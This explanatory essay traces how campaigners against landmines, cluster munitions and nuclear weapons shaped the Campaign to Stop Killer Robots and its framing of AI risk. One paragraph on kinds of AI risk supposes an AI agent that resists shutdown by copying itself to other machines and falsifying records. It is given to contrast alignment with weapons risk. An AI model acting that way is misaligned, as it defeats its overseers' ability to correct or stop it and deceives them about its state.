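# How landmine, cluster munition and nuclear campaigners shaped the framing of AI risk

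## The earlier weapons campaigns and the range of AI risks

Humanitarian disarmament means banning or restricting weapons because of the harm they do to people, rather than to preserve a balance of power between states. Since the early 1990s, coalitions of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) have used this approach to win treaties against antipersonnel landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. From 2008 onward, some of the people who ran those campaigns took up artificial intelligence, focusing on autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners call these weapons "killer robots". In April 2013 a coalition of NGOs launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to seek a ban. According to Ethik und Militär's *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2014), the organisers modelled the campaign on those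 against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers.

Weapons are only part of what people fear from AI. Another concern is alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend, which would exist even if no army ever used AI. The weapons campaigners already had a way of describing a dangerous technology and getting governments to act on it. Because they had developed it for earlier weapons, it suits some AI risks much better than others.

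### Landmines, 1992 to 1997

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on or touches it, and can lie in the ground for decades after a war has ended. By the late 1980s, relief agencies, medical charities and human rights groups kept finding mines in the countries where they worked. Six organisations formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. The Nobel Prize organisation's history, *International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, lists them as Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. Jody Williams, the campaign's coordinator, shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the campaign and later recalled in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (1999) that most governments and militaries had thought a ban utopian.

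Governments first took up the problem in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a Geneva forum that by custom decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. A review conference there ended on 3 May 1996 with tighter rules on mines but no ban. As it closed, Canada offered to host a meeting of governments that wanted to go further. They came to Ottawa that October expecting to draw up a plan, but the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to negotiate a complete ban within a year. According to Williams, even the governments most in favour of a ban were "horrified". But they had just signed a declaration saying they wanted one, so it was awkward to refuse.

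They finished the text of the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo in September 1997, and by Williams's count 121 governments signed it in Ottawa that December. The United States, Russia and China did not sign. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a campaigners' guide by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, reports that 94 member states have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, though five European members withdrew from the treaty in 2025 and 2026.

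### Cluster munitions, 2003 to 2008

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009) describes a French artillery shell that spread 63 of them over 10,000 to 18,000 square metres, roughly one and a half to two and a half football pitches. Some fail to go off on landing and lie there, much like mines, until a farmer or a child disturbs them.

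NGOs launched the Cluster Munition Coalition in The Hague on 13 November 2003, after American-led forces had used cluster munitions heavily in Afghanistan and Iraq. Its first demands were fairly modest. According to the coalition's *Why the CMC?*, it called for an immediate moratorium on use, money for affected areas, and an admission by states that they were responsible for the explosives they left behind.

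The complete ban came later, by a familiar route. After talks in the traditional forum failed, Norway opened a separate process in February 2007, which the Cluster Munition Coalition (2013) credits with producing the treaty. Representatives of 107 governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation. The Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions*, from the campaigns' own research service, found that dozens of these governments had gone from adamantly defending the weapon to accepting a comprehensive prohibition between 2006 and the end of 2008.

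### Nuclear weapons, 2007 to 2017

International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) launched the third campaign, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), in Vienna in April 2007. IPPNW says the landmine campaign inspired the founders. For several years ICAN asked for a "nuclear weapons convention", a comprehensive agreement to eliminate the weapons. Such an agreement made little sense without the countries that had nuclear weapons, and they were not interested.

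At a 2010 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the member states jointly expressed concern at the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. ICAN and sympathetic governments built on that phrase because they wanted to make nuclear disarmament a discussion about people instead of deterrence, as the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *ICAN's mission* explains. According to ICAN's own timeline, more than 150 campaigners met in Vienna in April 2012 and agreed to stress the harm the weapons do, and by March 2013 over 500 were gathering in Oslo to press for a treaty that simply banned them. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted at the UN in New York to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

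Tilman Ruff, one of ICAN's founders, describes the strategy as "stigmatise – prohibit – eliminate", and says it had already worked for other inhumane weapons. Elimination comes last because ICAN wanted other states to outlaw nuclear weapons first, so that stigma would put pressure on the states that had them. Traditional nuclear diplomacy instead began by seeking reductions from those states. ICAN's strategy was much riskier than the landmine campaigners', because many states that signed the landmine treaty had mines to destroy. States without nuclear weapons led the nuclear treaty, over fierce opposition from several that had them, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. If the treaty is to reduce arsenals at all, it will have to do so almost entirely through stigma.

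### The method the campaigns came to share

Put side by side, the campaigns yield something close to a recipe:

1. Document the victims. The landmine groups had field staff who treated, fed or interviewed people whom mines had injured, and Williams regards this experience as the basis of the campaign's credibility. Governments had military data on mines and very little on what happened to farmers.
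2. Call the weapon indiscriminate. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians. A mine cannot tell one footstep from another, which is why ICBL-CMC's *Why the Ban on Landmines?* (2022), from the organisation that now unites the landmine and cluster munition campaigns, calls it "inherently indiscriminate".
3. Demand a complete ban. If the fault lies in the weapon itself, no rule about careful use will cure it. A total prohibition is also easier to explain to the public than a technical standard for, say, self-destructing mines.
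4. Build a broad coalition under a small steering committee. The six founders of the landmine campaign formed its committee in 1993 and added members, including national campaigns from Afghanistan, Cambodia, Kenya and South Africa, in 1996 and 1997. The campaign had no central office. Each member worked in whatever way suited its own country, and by 1999 there were more than 1,200 of them.
5. Ally with middle-sized states. Campaigners need at least one champion state, a government willing to lead and host the negotiations, as Canada did for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions. Norway also paid for ICAN's office in Geneva.
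6. Leave any forum where one state can block. The landmine negotiators could fall back on a two-thirds vote, and the nuclear treaty went through the UN General Assembly, where majorities decide.
7. Stigmatise the states that stay out. During the CCW talks of 1995 and 1996, landmine campaigners published lists that praised governments in favour of a ban and shamed those against it. Once a treaty exists, the hope is that using the weapon will damage the reputation of any government, member or not.

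No campaign followed all of these steps from the start. The cluster munition groups began without step three, and ICAN spent its early years asking for an agreement that needed the nuclear powers' consent. Campaigners worked out the steps by trial and error, then kept using them.

This approach has an excellent record of getting treaties adopted against the wishes of great powers, but its effect on behaviour is harder to judge. ICBL-CMC credits the landmine treaty with a dramatic fall in the use, production and trade of mines. However, the International Human Rights Clinic reports that armed forces have used mines and cluster munitions widely in recent conflicts, including in Ukraine.

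### Blinding lasers and the pre-emptive ban

All of these treaties dealt with weapons that armies already had. Advocates of a treaty on autonomous weapons look to a smaller case from 1995 as a precedent for a pre-emptive ban, one that governments agree to before a weapon is in wide use.

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed that an international Red Cross conference declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Louise Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), recounts in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that little came of the proposal because most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to find out whether anyone was building them, what they would do to the eye, and whether existing law already forbade them. Some sceptical officials asked whether it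 wasn't better to be blinded than killed. Others could not see why the law should limit harm to enemy soldiers in battle.

Two developments changed the mood on blinding lasers in 1995. First, it became clear that the weapons were real and would spread beyond one or two armies. Norinco, a Chinese company, offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, with a sales leaflet that listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among its uses, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind at up to a kilometre. Second, Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon. The United States had been the only delegation to oppose a new protocol in January, but on 1 September its defense secretary announced a policy against lasers designed to blind. The CCW's member states adopted the ban on 13 October.

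States agreed to this ban at the same review conference that disappointed the landmine campaigners, under the same consensus rule. That rule prevents a ban only when a powerful state still objects strongly enough, and by October none did in the case of blinding lasers, partly because the ban prohibited so little. The ICRC had wanted to outlaw blinding as a method of warfare. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked or ordinarily corrected eye. Armies may still use lasers to find ranges and mark targets, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident.

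Twenty years later, Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum to CCW delegates, presented the protocol as a model for banning killer robots. It reported that nobody, including states outside the protocol, had used blinding lasers in armed conflict, and suggested that stigma may have contributed. It was right to be tentative, since armies had given up so little that they valued. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015) replied that the argument overlooked crucial distinctions between the two kinds of weapon, although she too wanted new regulation. One difference is that a blinding laser is a particular device with a single, easily imagined effect, while autonomy is a capacity that engineers could add to almost any weapon.

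### How scholars describe this kind of campaigning

Political scientists who study advocacy call one of these tactics framing, which means describing an issue so that certain features, causes and remedies stand out. ICAN's shift after 2010 is a clear example. The warheads were the same, but discussing burned and irradiated people leads to different remedies than discussing deterrence.

Grafting is attaching a new rule to one that people already accept. The landmine campaigners could graft their ban onto the rule against indiscriminate attacks. The ICRC could not do the same for a ban on blinding lasers, because a laser hits what the soldier points it at, and Doswald-Beck admits that this made the ICRC's job harder. It grafted the ban onto the rule against unnecessary suffering instead, and onto the old revulsion at poison gas. Its 1994 brochure was titled *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers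 1990s?*, and the cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

A venue shift moves negotiations from a blocked forum to one with more favourable rules, as when Norway moved talks on cluster munitions out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

A gatekeeper is an established organisation whose decision to adopt an issue leads others to adopt it. Human Rights Watch was the gatekeeper for blinding lasers in 1995. The idea helps explain why some weapons attract campaigns and others don't. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, Charli Carpenter (2011) points out that campaigners have managed to ban some weapons since the early 1990s, but at least as many comparable ones never attracted a campaign. She attributes much of the difference to choices by the best-connected organisations, rather than to states or to the individuals who first raise an alarm.

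Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, think this gives the big organisations too much credit. They compared six disarmament campaigns, using interviews, links between websites and campaigners' career histories, and found much the same people and methods each time. They argue that this is partly because a coalition is much harder to build than to keep going, and because knowledge of UN procedure or weapons law remains useful after a treaty is signed, so people look for another issue where it applies. They also attribute much of the influence to "issue professionals", campaigners who take their expertise and contacts from one organisation or campaign to the next and steer the agenda towards what they know how to do.

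One can accept this without doubting anyone's sincerity. Landmine campaigners presumably went on to cluster munitions because they cared about people losing their legs, as well as because they knew the diplomats. But if Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen are even partly right, experienced campaigners would probably have applied the recipe to AI whether or not it fit, so their use of it is weak evidence that it does.

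### Kinds of AI risk

Whether the framing of the earlier weapons campaigns fits depends on the AI risk. Autonomous weapons are the most obvious candidate, and campaigners also object to AI systems that suggest targets for people to approve. Other risks come from misuse outside the armed forces, such as using AI to commit fraud, break into computers or get help with making a pathogen. Bias and surveillance differ from both, because the harm usually comes from institutions doing their ordinary work, such as an employer whose screening software marks down qualified applicants or a police force that tracks faces in the street.

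In all of these cases, people choose to use a system, and the objection is to what they use it for or how carelessly they use it. A misaligned system, by contrast, pursues something its designers and users did not intend. The most serious form of misalignment is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop capable AI systems, whether or not these are weapons. The people most worried about loss of control are thinking of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks.

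A weapon that follows orders perfectly can still be objectionable. Human Rights Watch points out that abusive leaders could turn autonomous weapons on civilians without fearing the mutiny that human troops might stage. Suppose a ruler orders armed drones to fire on everyone at a banned demonstration, and the drones identify the crowd correctly, fire, and stop when told to. The drones have not malfunctioned, and they are aligned in the narrow sense of doing what their user intends. Making them follow orders more reliably would only make them more useful to the ruler.

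Suppose a company gives an AI agent the job of keeping an online service running. Engineers find a fault in the agent and decide to shut it down for repairs. Because a shutdown would interrupt the service, the agent copies itself to other machines and alters the records so that the engineers believe they have shut it down. No one in this example intends harm, and there is no weapon for a treaty to prohibit. The fault would cause a small company serious but limited trouble, but in a far more capable system with access to power grids or financial markets, it could cause a catastrophe.

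A ban on autonomous weapons would address the drones but not the agent, and better alignment research might fix the agent but would do nothing for the demonstrators. The risks do overlap in some cases. The International Human Rights Clinic warns that biased algorithms could lead autonomous weapons to discriminate by race, and a weapon that began choosing targets its commander never intended would be both a weapons problem and an alignment problem. But landmine campaigners can point to a specific object they want to eliminate wherever it is found, whereas a misaligned AI system may look exactly like a well-behaved one until it does something wrong.

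## How landmine campaigners took up autonomous weapons, 2007 to 2013

The first warnings came from outside the disarmament world. In 2007 a journalist at a press conference asked Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, about military robots. *How To Save Mankind From A New Breed Of Killer Robots*, a BuzzFeed feature (Topol, 2016), reports that Sharkey knew nothing about them and planned a quick look online one night, but spent half a year on military planning documents. He concluded that the United States wanted to build robots that could decide for themselves whom to kill.

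That August, Sharkey (2007) warned in the *Guardian* article *Robot wars are a reality* that armies were about to hand these decisions to machines "not bright enough to be called stupid". He imagined a robot shooting a little girl because she pointed her ice cream at it to share. *Scientific American*, reporting his views, noted that computers could not pick out a cow in a barnyard, let alone an enemy in the smoke of battle. Software can now recognise a cow, but the objection was reasonable at the time.

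Sharkey was less settled on what governments should do. In the *Guardian* he asked for international legislation and a code of ethics. He proposed to *Scientific American* a global ban until the weapons could obey the laws of war. *The grim reality of robots at war* (Sharkey, 2008) called for legislation about "how, where and when" armies could use autonomous robots, which sounds more like regulation than a ban.

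### Landmine Action's call, March 2008

In early 2008, the London group Landmine Action was busy with negotiations for the cluster munition treaty, which governments adopted in Dublin that May. In late March, it called for a similar treaty against robots that decide for themselves when to kill. According to the Rag Blog's *Group Protests Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), which reprints a news agency's summary of a *New Scientist* story, the group made the call because American forces had machine-gun robots that soldiers operated by remote control, and the Pentagon wanted later versions to work without supervision.

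Richard Moyes, the landmine group's director of policy and research, compared such robots with the latest cluster bombs rather than with mines. These bombs release tens of bomblets, which come down by parachute and scan the ground with infrared sensors. If a bomblet finds a source of heat, such as an engine, it attacks it. Otherwise it blows itself up high in the air, so that it won't lie in a field for years.

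The design deals with the usual complaint about cluster munitions, but Moyes still objected because a sensor rather than a person was choosing the target. "Our concern is that humans, not sensors, should make targeting decisions," he said, and he applied the same reasoning to robots that would have to tell soldiers from civilians. This argument allowed the weapons campaigners to extend their work to AI. It differed from their earlier cases, which they had built on injuries they could document, because it would apply even to a sensor that had never hurt a civilian.

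Little came of the call. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, Moyes wanted to campaign on autonomous weapons after the cluster munition campaign, but found little support within his own organisation. They also cite Charli Carpenter's finding that Human Rights Watch and the ICRC at first turned the issue down as "too science-fiction". Governments had said much the same about blinding lasers in 1986.

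### The academics organise, 2009 to 2010

In September 2009 Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann, and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in Sheffield. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) asked governments to start discussing an arms control regime for military robots. The proposed agenda went beyond a prohibition on armed autonomous systems to include limits on the range and weapons of remote-controlled ones, a ban on arming uncrewed systems with nuclear weapons, and a ban on robot weapons in space.

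A year later ICRAC held a workshop in Berlin, where a majority of participants voted for a longer and firmer text. They wanted to prohibit the further development, acquisition, deployment and use of armed autonomous robots, and to restrict the number, endurance and minimum size of remote-controlled ones. They also thought automated systems were already pushing the pace of operations beyond what people could responsibly manage, and they wrote of a "nightmare" in which humans surrender control over security and the use of force to an armed technology.

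Hardly anyone noticed the Berlin meeting. The Register (2010), a technology news site, reported on it mainly to make fun of it, and wrote that "nobody serious" had paid Sharkey any attention. Sharkey told Topol that ICRAC "could not have the international discussion going at all".

### The campaigners return to the issue, 2010 to 2012

Jody Williams, who had coordinated the landmine campaign, took up autonomous weapons after reading about drones. In 2010, while researching extrajudicial killings, she read experts who compared drones to the Ford Model T, an early and primitive version of what was coming. She told her husband, Steve Goose, who headed arms work at Human Rights Watch and whom she had met through the landmine campaign. Topol dates the first informal talks about a new coalition to this period. In April 2011 Williams published an article in an intelligence ethics journal that called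 for a ban on "fully autonomous attack and kill robotic weapons".

Moyes had meanwhile left his job, and in 2011 he and Thomas Nash, who had coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition since 2004, set up a small organisation called Article 36. It was named after the provision of the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol that obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be legal. Nash told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that he and Moyes could not find an existing organisation that would let them work on any weapon that needed attention. Their first big subject was the bombing and shelling of towns, and their next was autonomous weapons. On 5 March 2012 Article 36 became the first NGO to call publicly for an international ban on autonomous weapons.

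In *Ban autonomous armed robots*, Bolton, Nash and Moyes made the comparison with landmines that Moyes had passed over four years earlier. They admitted that it might seem "stretched". A mine responds to the pressure of a foot and a robot might respond to a shape on an infrared sensor, but in both cases a machine responds to a signal with violence. They thought this was the root of the problem, writing that "it is killing by machine". They therefore wanted a line that ran from the anti-vehicle mine, which remains legal, to the most complex systems in development.

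Under this argument, a machine's intelligence hardly matters, and an anti-vehicle mine, which has none, is unacceptable along with the most advanced robot. The comparison made it easy to treat a ban on robots as an extension of the ban on mines. It also led the landmine campaigners to take up AI as the latest kind of automatic trigger, rather than out of worry that a machine might pursue goals of its own.

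Human Rights Watch was slower to take up the issue. Mary Wareham, its advocacy director for arms, told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that autonomous weapons first appeared in an internal planning memo in October 2011, which colleagues "passed around internally for about a year with no particular urgency". Work sped up during 2012, when Wareham travelled to Sheffield, spent four hours talking with Sharkey at his home and told him that Human Rights Watch intended to campaign.

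On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report which argued mainly that autonomous weapons could not comply with the laws of war. Goose edited it and Williams commented on drafts. In the press release, Goose turned the old objection that such weapons were science fiction into a reason to act early, urging governments to act "before killer robots cross the line from science fiction to feasibility" (Human Rights Watch, 2012). Two days later the US Defense Department issued its first policy on autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch called this in effect the world's first moratorium, though it was temporary and senior officials could waive it.

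### The founding meeting and the London launch

According to its own records, the coalition already existed when *Losing Humanity* appeared. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' launch announcement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), dates the founding meeting to 19 October 2012 in New York, twenty years to the month after the landmine campaign began. The campaign's *Our first year of campaigning* lists the seven organisations present: ICRAC, Article 36, Human Rights Watch, IKV Pax Christi, Mines Action Canada, the Nobel Women's Initiative and the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. Two more joined the steering committee soon afterwards.

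Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen instead date the meeting to 17 November, two days before the report. They also list seven founders, but with Facing Finance, Peace Movement Aotearoa and a Latin American network in place of ICRAC, Pugwash and the Nobel Women's Initiative. The campaign's version is probably right, because its organisers wrote it within about a year of the meeting and Article 36's *Killer robots debate gets serious* also gives October as the date. Wareham, in *Passing the Baton*, remembers "a dozen activists from a handful of" organisations, which fits either list.

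The campaign launched publicly in London. On 22 April 2013 the steering committee held a conference for 60 people from 33 NGOs, and the next day a friendly-looking robot handed out stickers in Parliament Square.

The phrase "killer robots" is much older than the campaign. Wareham told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that Williams coined it, and Williams may well have chosen it for the campaign, but *Newsweek* ran an article called "Birth of the Killer Robots" in 1984. Sparrow published a philosophy paper titled "Killer Robots" in 2007, and Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009) mentions an article by Sharkey called "March of the killer robots".

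The name attracted attention and some ridicule. The organisers tried to limit the damage in the launch announcement, where Sharkey explained that killer robots "are not self-willed 'Terminator'-style robots" but computer-directed weapons that find and attack targets once someone has launched them. This was accurate about the technology and sensible for a campaign that wanted diplomats to take it seriously. But from its first day, the best-known campaign about dangerous AI was telling people not to think about machines with a will of their own.

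### Who ran the coalition

The steering committee made the decisions, and other groups could join if they supported a ban. Wareham told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that the organisations at the New York meeting agreed on the goal, appointed themselves leaders, and then invited others to endorse what they had decided. Human Rights Watch supplied the coordinator. At the launch the committee had nine members, most of which had worked on mines or cluster munitions.

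| Member | Connection to earlier weapons campaigns |
|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch | Co-founded the landmine campaign; worked for the bans on cluster munitions and blinding lasers |
| Article 36 (UK) | Nash had coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition and Moyes had co-chaired it |
| Mines Action Canada | Canadian partner of the landmine campaign; founding member of the Cluster Munition Coalition |
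| IKV Pax Christi (Netherlands) | Co-founded the Cluster Munition Coalition |
| Association for Aid and Relief, Japan | Helped persuade Japan to join the landmine treaty |
| Nobel Women's Initiative | Williams set it up with five other Nobel laureates |
| Pugwash Conferences | Scientists' organisation opposed to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons |
| Women's International League for Peace and Freedom | Long-established peace organisation that favours total disarmament |
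| ICRAC | None as an organisation; founded by academics |

The personal connections were closer than the table shows. Wareham wrote her university thesis on landmines. According to Human Rights Watch's *Mary Wareham*, she helped Williams coordinate the landmine campaign in 1996 and 1997, set up the research project that monitors the treaty, and then worked on cluster munitions for Oxfam New Zealand. She ran the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots until March 2021. Goose chaired the joint landmine and cluster munition coalition when the new campaign began.

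Moyes told a committee of the UK Parliament that he had started out in landmine clearance and bomb disposal. *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, a submission from Article 36 (Minor, 2023), notes that by 2023 he was coordinating Stop Killer Robots and sat on the British defence ministry's advisory panel on AI ethics. Fifteen years earlier, he had tried and failed to interest his colleagues in autonomous weapons.

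The campaigners openly modelled the new campaign on their earlier ones. A few days before the launch, Goose told IPS (*Global Campaign to Ban Killer Robots Will Sidestep Landmines*) that he expected the coalition to work "in a similar fashion" to the ones on landmines and cluster munitions. He named the pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers as a second model. Wareham later wrote that the founders had no money, staff or allies at the start but were "confident in our tried and tested methodology". She also told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that the landmine campaign "forms the backbone" of everything her division had done since.

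The campaigners could not reuse all of their earlier methods. The landmine campaign had begun with victims, but nobody had yet been hurt by the kind of weapon they now wanted to ban. Laura Boillot, who had managed the cluster munition campaign before she joined Article 36, said that much of that work had been bringing in victims' perspectives, and "we can't do that with killer robots because these weapons haven't been used". The campaigners also had no champion state. Goose told IPS that it was too early to say which governments would lead, and that the choice of forum was still open.

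### Did a gatekeeper or a circle of professionals start it?

Autonomous weapons seemed a poor choice of target when the campaigners took up the issue in 2012. There were no victims and no champion, the technology was hard to explain, and some people in humanitarian circles thought robots might spare civilians by making fewer mistakes than soldiers. The same organisations were also already running two other campaigns, on nuclear weapons and on explosive weapons in towns.

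Carpenter attributes the issue's rise to its adoption by a gatekeeper organisation, Human Rights Watch. When *Losing Humanity* came out, she wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that the presence or absence of Human Rights Watch and the ICRC was "the single most important variable" in whether a weapons campaign became prominent. She expected the issue to move from the sidelines to the centre of humanitarian disarmament, partly because of Human Rights Watch's standing and partly because a full report shows a commitment that a press release does not. She also thought the report had made the argument clearer by distinguishing autonomous weapons from drones.

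In 2011 Carpenter had used autonomous weapons as an example of an issue that went nowhere because the big organisations ignored it, so it is hard to accuse her of fitting her theory to the result. Once one of those organisations took up the issue, it advanced quickly. By the campaign's count, it had 48 member organisations in 23 countries by November 2013, and that month the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to hold talks. A year earlier, the campaigners noted, no government had expressed any concern. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter presents the episode as an illustration of how the agenda gets set.

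Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen credit the circle of issue professionals around the earlier campaigns. They compared the landmine, cluster munition, small arms, nuclear, explosive weapons and killer robot campaigns. For each one, they counted the links between the websites of the officially listed partners and calculated which organisations were most central. They then interviewed people at those organisations, asked them who else mattered, and traced individual careers through campaign documents and LinkedIn and Facebook profiles.

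They found that each new coalition formed among groups that had worked together before, whether or not those groups knew much about the weapon. The campaigners reused the humanitarian framing even where it fitted badly, as with small arms, which can be aimed at particular people. New campaigns tended to start when an old one wound down and its staff had time, rather than after a dramatic event. Organisations then hurry to define the next issue, they argue, because whoever starts a campaign decides how others will discuss the issue. On their reading, Human Rights Watch took up autonomous weapons in 2012 because it did not want to lose control of the subject to Article 36, which had started first.

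The website links are the weakest part of this evidence. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom scored as the most central organisation in the killer robot campaign, but when Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen searched its disarmament programme's site in 2017, they found 28 mentions of "killer robots" and 228 of "nuclear ban negotiations". They take this as a sign that some members had signed up without committing much. It also suggests that links are a poor guide to who does the work. The interviews and career histories are much more persuasive, and they support Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen's account. Moyes wanted this campaign in 2008, could not get his employer to take it up, and started an organisation where he could pursue it. A planning memo, a call from old colleagues and a conversation in a kitchen partly explain why Human Rights Watch changed its mind, which Carpenter's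 theory does not.

The order of events also causes a problem for Carpenter. She writes that nine organisations joined the steering committee within a month of Human Rights Watch's report, but by the campaign's account seven of them had formed it a month before the report. This doesn't defeat her argument, because Human Rights Watch called the October meeting, so its decision still came first even if its report did not. The ICRC's role is harder to reconcile with her argument. Carpenter points to a September 2011 speech by its president, Jakob Kellenberger, as the moment the issue became respectable. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen found that Kellenberger said in the speech that nobody had yet weaponised such systems and asked his audience to consider that they might cause fewer civilian casualties, which is hardly an endorsement of a ban.

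The rival account is least convincing about competition. Williams and Goose were discussing a coalition in 2010, before Article 36 existed, so Human Rights Watch was not simply reacting to it. The supposed competitors also had close ties. Boillot (2013) mentions in *Killer Robots* that Article 36 staff belonged to ICRAC, and all three organisations sat on the same committee from the first meeting. The idea that campaigns begin when people have time to spare doesn't fit the evidence well either, since Boillot complained that running three weapons campaigns at once had left all of them short of money and attention.

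ICRAC's founders raised a prohibition in 2009, and the Berlin participants demanded one in 2010. This contradicts Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen's further claim that the NGOs replaced ICRAC's call for regulation with a ban. They argue that a ban suited the NGOs' skills, while regulation would have required technical knowledge that only the academics had. The NGOs did narrow the agenda to one type of weapon and one demand. They dropped or sidelined limits on remote-controlled drones, the rules for nuclear and space weapons, and the fear of wars too fast for people to manage. "We don't do arms control," Wareham said of Human Rights Watch. "What we do is humanitarian disarmament." So the professionals did shape the issue to fit what they knew, but by narrowing it rather than by replacing regulation with a ban. Their cuts included the part of ICRAC's programme closest to later fears about losing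 control of AI.

On balance, the professionals best explain why these organisations picked autonomous weapons, and Carpenter's is the best account of why people listened. Sharkey had been giving talks and writing articles for five years with almost no effect. "Once those NGOs got into the bed with us, we were away," he told Topol. It is hard to be sure that the campaign needed Human Rights Watch, because Article 36 had only seven months on its own before the October meeting, too short to show whether a small organisation could have succeeded alone. Drones were also in the news by then, unlike in 2008, and robots that choose their own targets must have sounded less like science fiction.

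Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen end by describing two "campaign pathologies": organisations start before there is money or political support, in order to be first, and they choose a framing that suits their staff even if it is unlikely to work. They report that participants at a 2018 meeting of disarmament professionals at Harvard had similar worries, and warned that humanitarian disarmament should not become a "wind-up" machine that applies the same tactics to every problem. The criticism about framing seems partly fair here, given how much the old method depended on victims. The criticism about starting too early is harder to apply to a pre-emptive ban, because the usual signs that an issue is ready for a campaign are casualties and a public outcry, and campaigners who waited for casualties would have missed the chance to prevent them.

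## How the case against killer robots changed from civilian harm to human dignity

*Losing Humanity*, published by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic in November 2012, based its case for a ban on killer robots mainly on what machines would be unable to do. Harvard Law School's notice of the publication, *IHRC report outlines concerns about killer robots*, gives the reason for a ban as "the danger they pose to civilians in armed conflict". By 2025 the campaign had a new mission statement that referred to human dignity and did not mention civilians.

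### The argument of *Losing Humanity*

*Losing Humanity* called the duty to tell soldiers from civilians, known as distinction, "arguably the bedrock principle" of the laws of war. In many wars the fighters wear no uniform, so soldiers have to judge people by their behaviour. The report's example was a frightened mother running after her two children and shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier would probably understand the scene, but a machine might detect one person running towards it and two more with weapons.

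Proportionality is even harder to assess. An attack on a military target is still illegal if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and there is no formula for comparing the two. Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. Human Rights Watch doubted that anyone could write a program to answer that question for every situation that might arise in battle.

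Besides obeying the law, some soldiers hold their fire out of pity. The report argued that a machine would lack the human qualities behind this restraint, as well as those that the law relies on.

Finally, it would be unclear whom to punish. Suppose an autonomous weapon mistakes a family for a group of fighters and kills them. The commander could say nobody had foreseen the mistake. The programmer and the manufacturer did not choose the target, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Human Rights Watch thought that if courts could hold no one accountable, the law would lose much of its power to deter.

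It concluded that governments should ban the weapons before any army used them. The landmine campaigners knew that an army is much harder to persuade once it has bought a weapon and trained with it.

The arguments about distinction and proportionality hold only as long as machines are bad at judging people and situations. The argument about accountability would still hold if machines became much better at this, although a weapon that made very few mistakes would leave courts with less to punish.

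### What came from the landmine campaign

*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, a 2019 paper by the German political scientists Rosert and Sauer, traces the focus on civilians back to the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. Rosert and Sauer report that when Human Rights Watch began looking into autonomous weapons in 2011, it was most interested in whether they were "inherently indiscriminate". Landmine campaigners use the same words about mines, and the argument had worked again against cluster munitions.

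A weapon can count as indiscriminate if soldiers cannot aim it at a particular military target, or if its effects spread beyond the target during or after the attack. Mines meet both criteria.

The argument against indiscriminate weapons fits autonomous weapons less well, because they do select particular targets. The objection is that they would select them badly. A mine cannot select targets at all, but that difference must have looked unimportant in 2012, when robots would have been very bad at it. Engineers can improve how a robot selects targets, though. Landmine campaigners had faced a similar problem when some governments favoured "smart" mines that disarmed themselves after a while. They could reply that even a smart mine cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. Opponents of autonomous weapons could not say the same of a robot that recognised civilians reliably.

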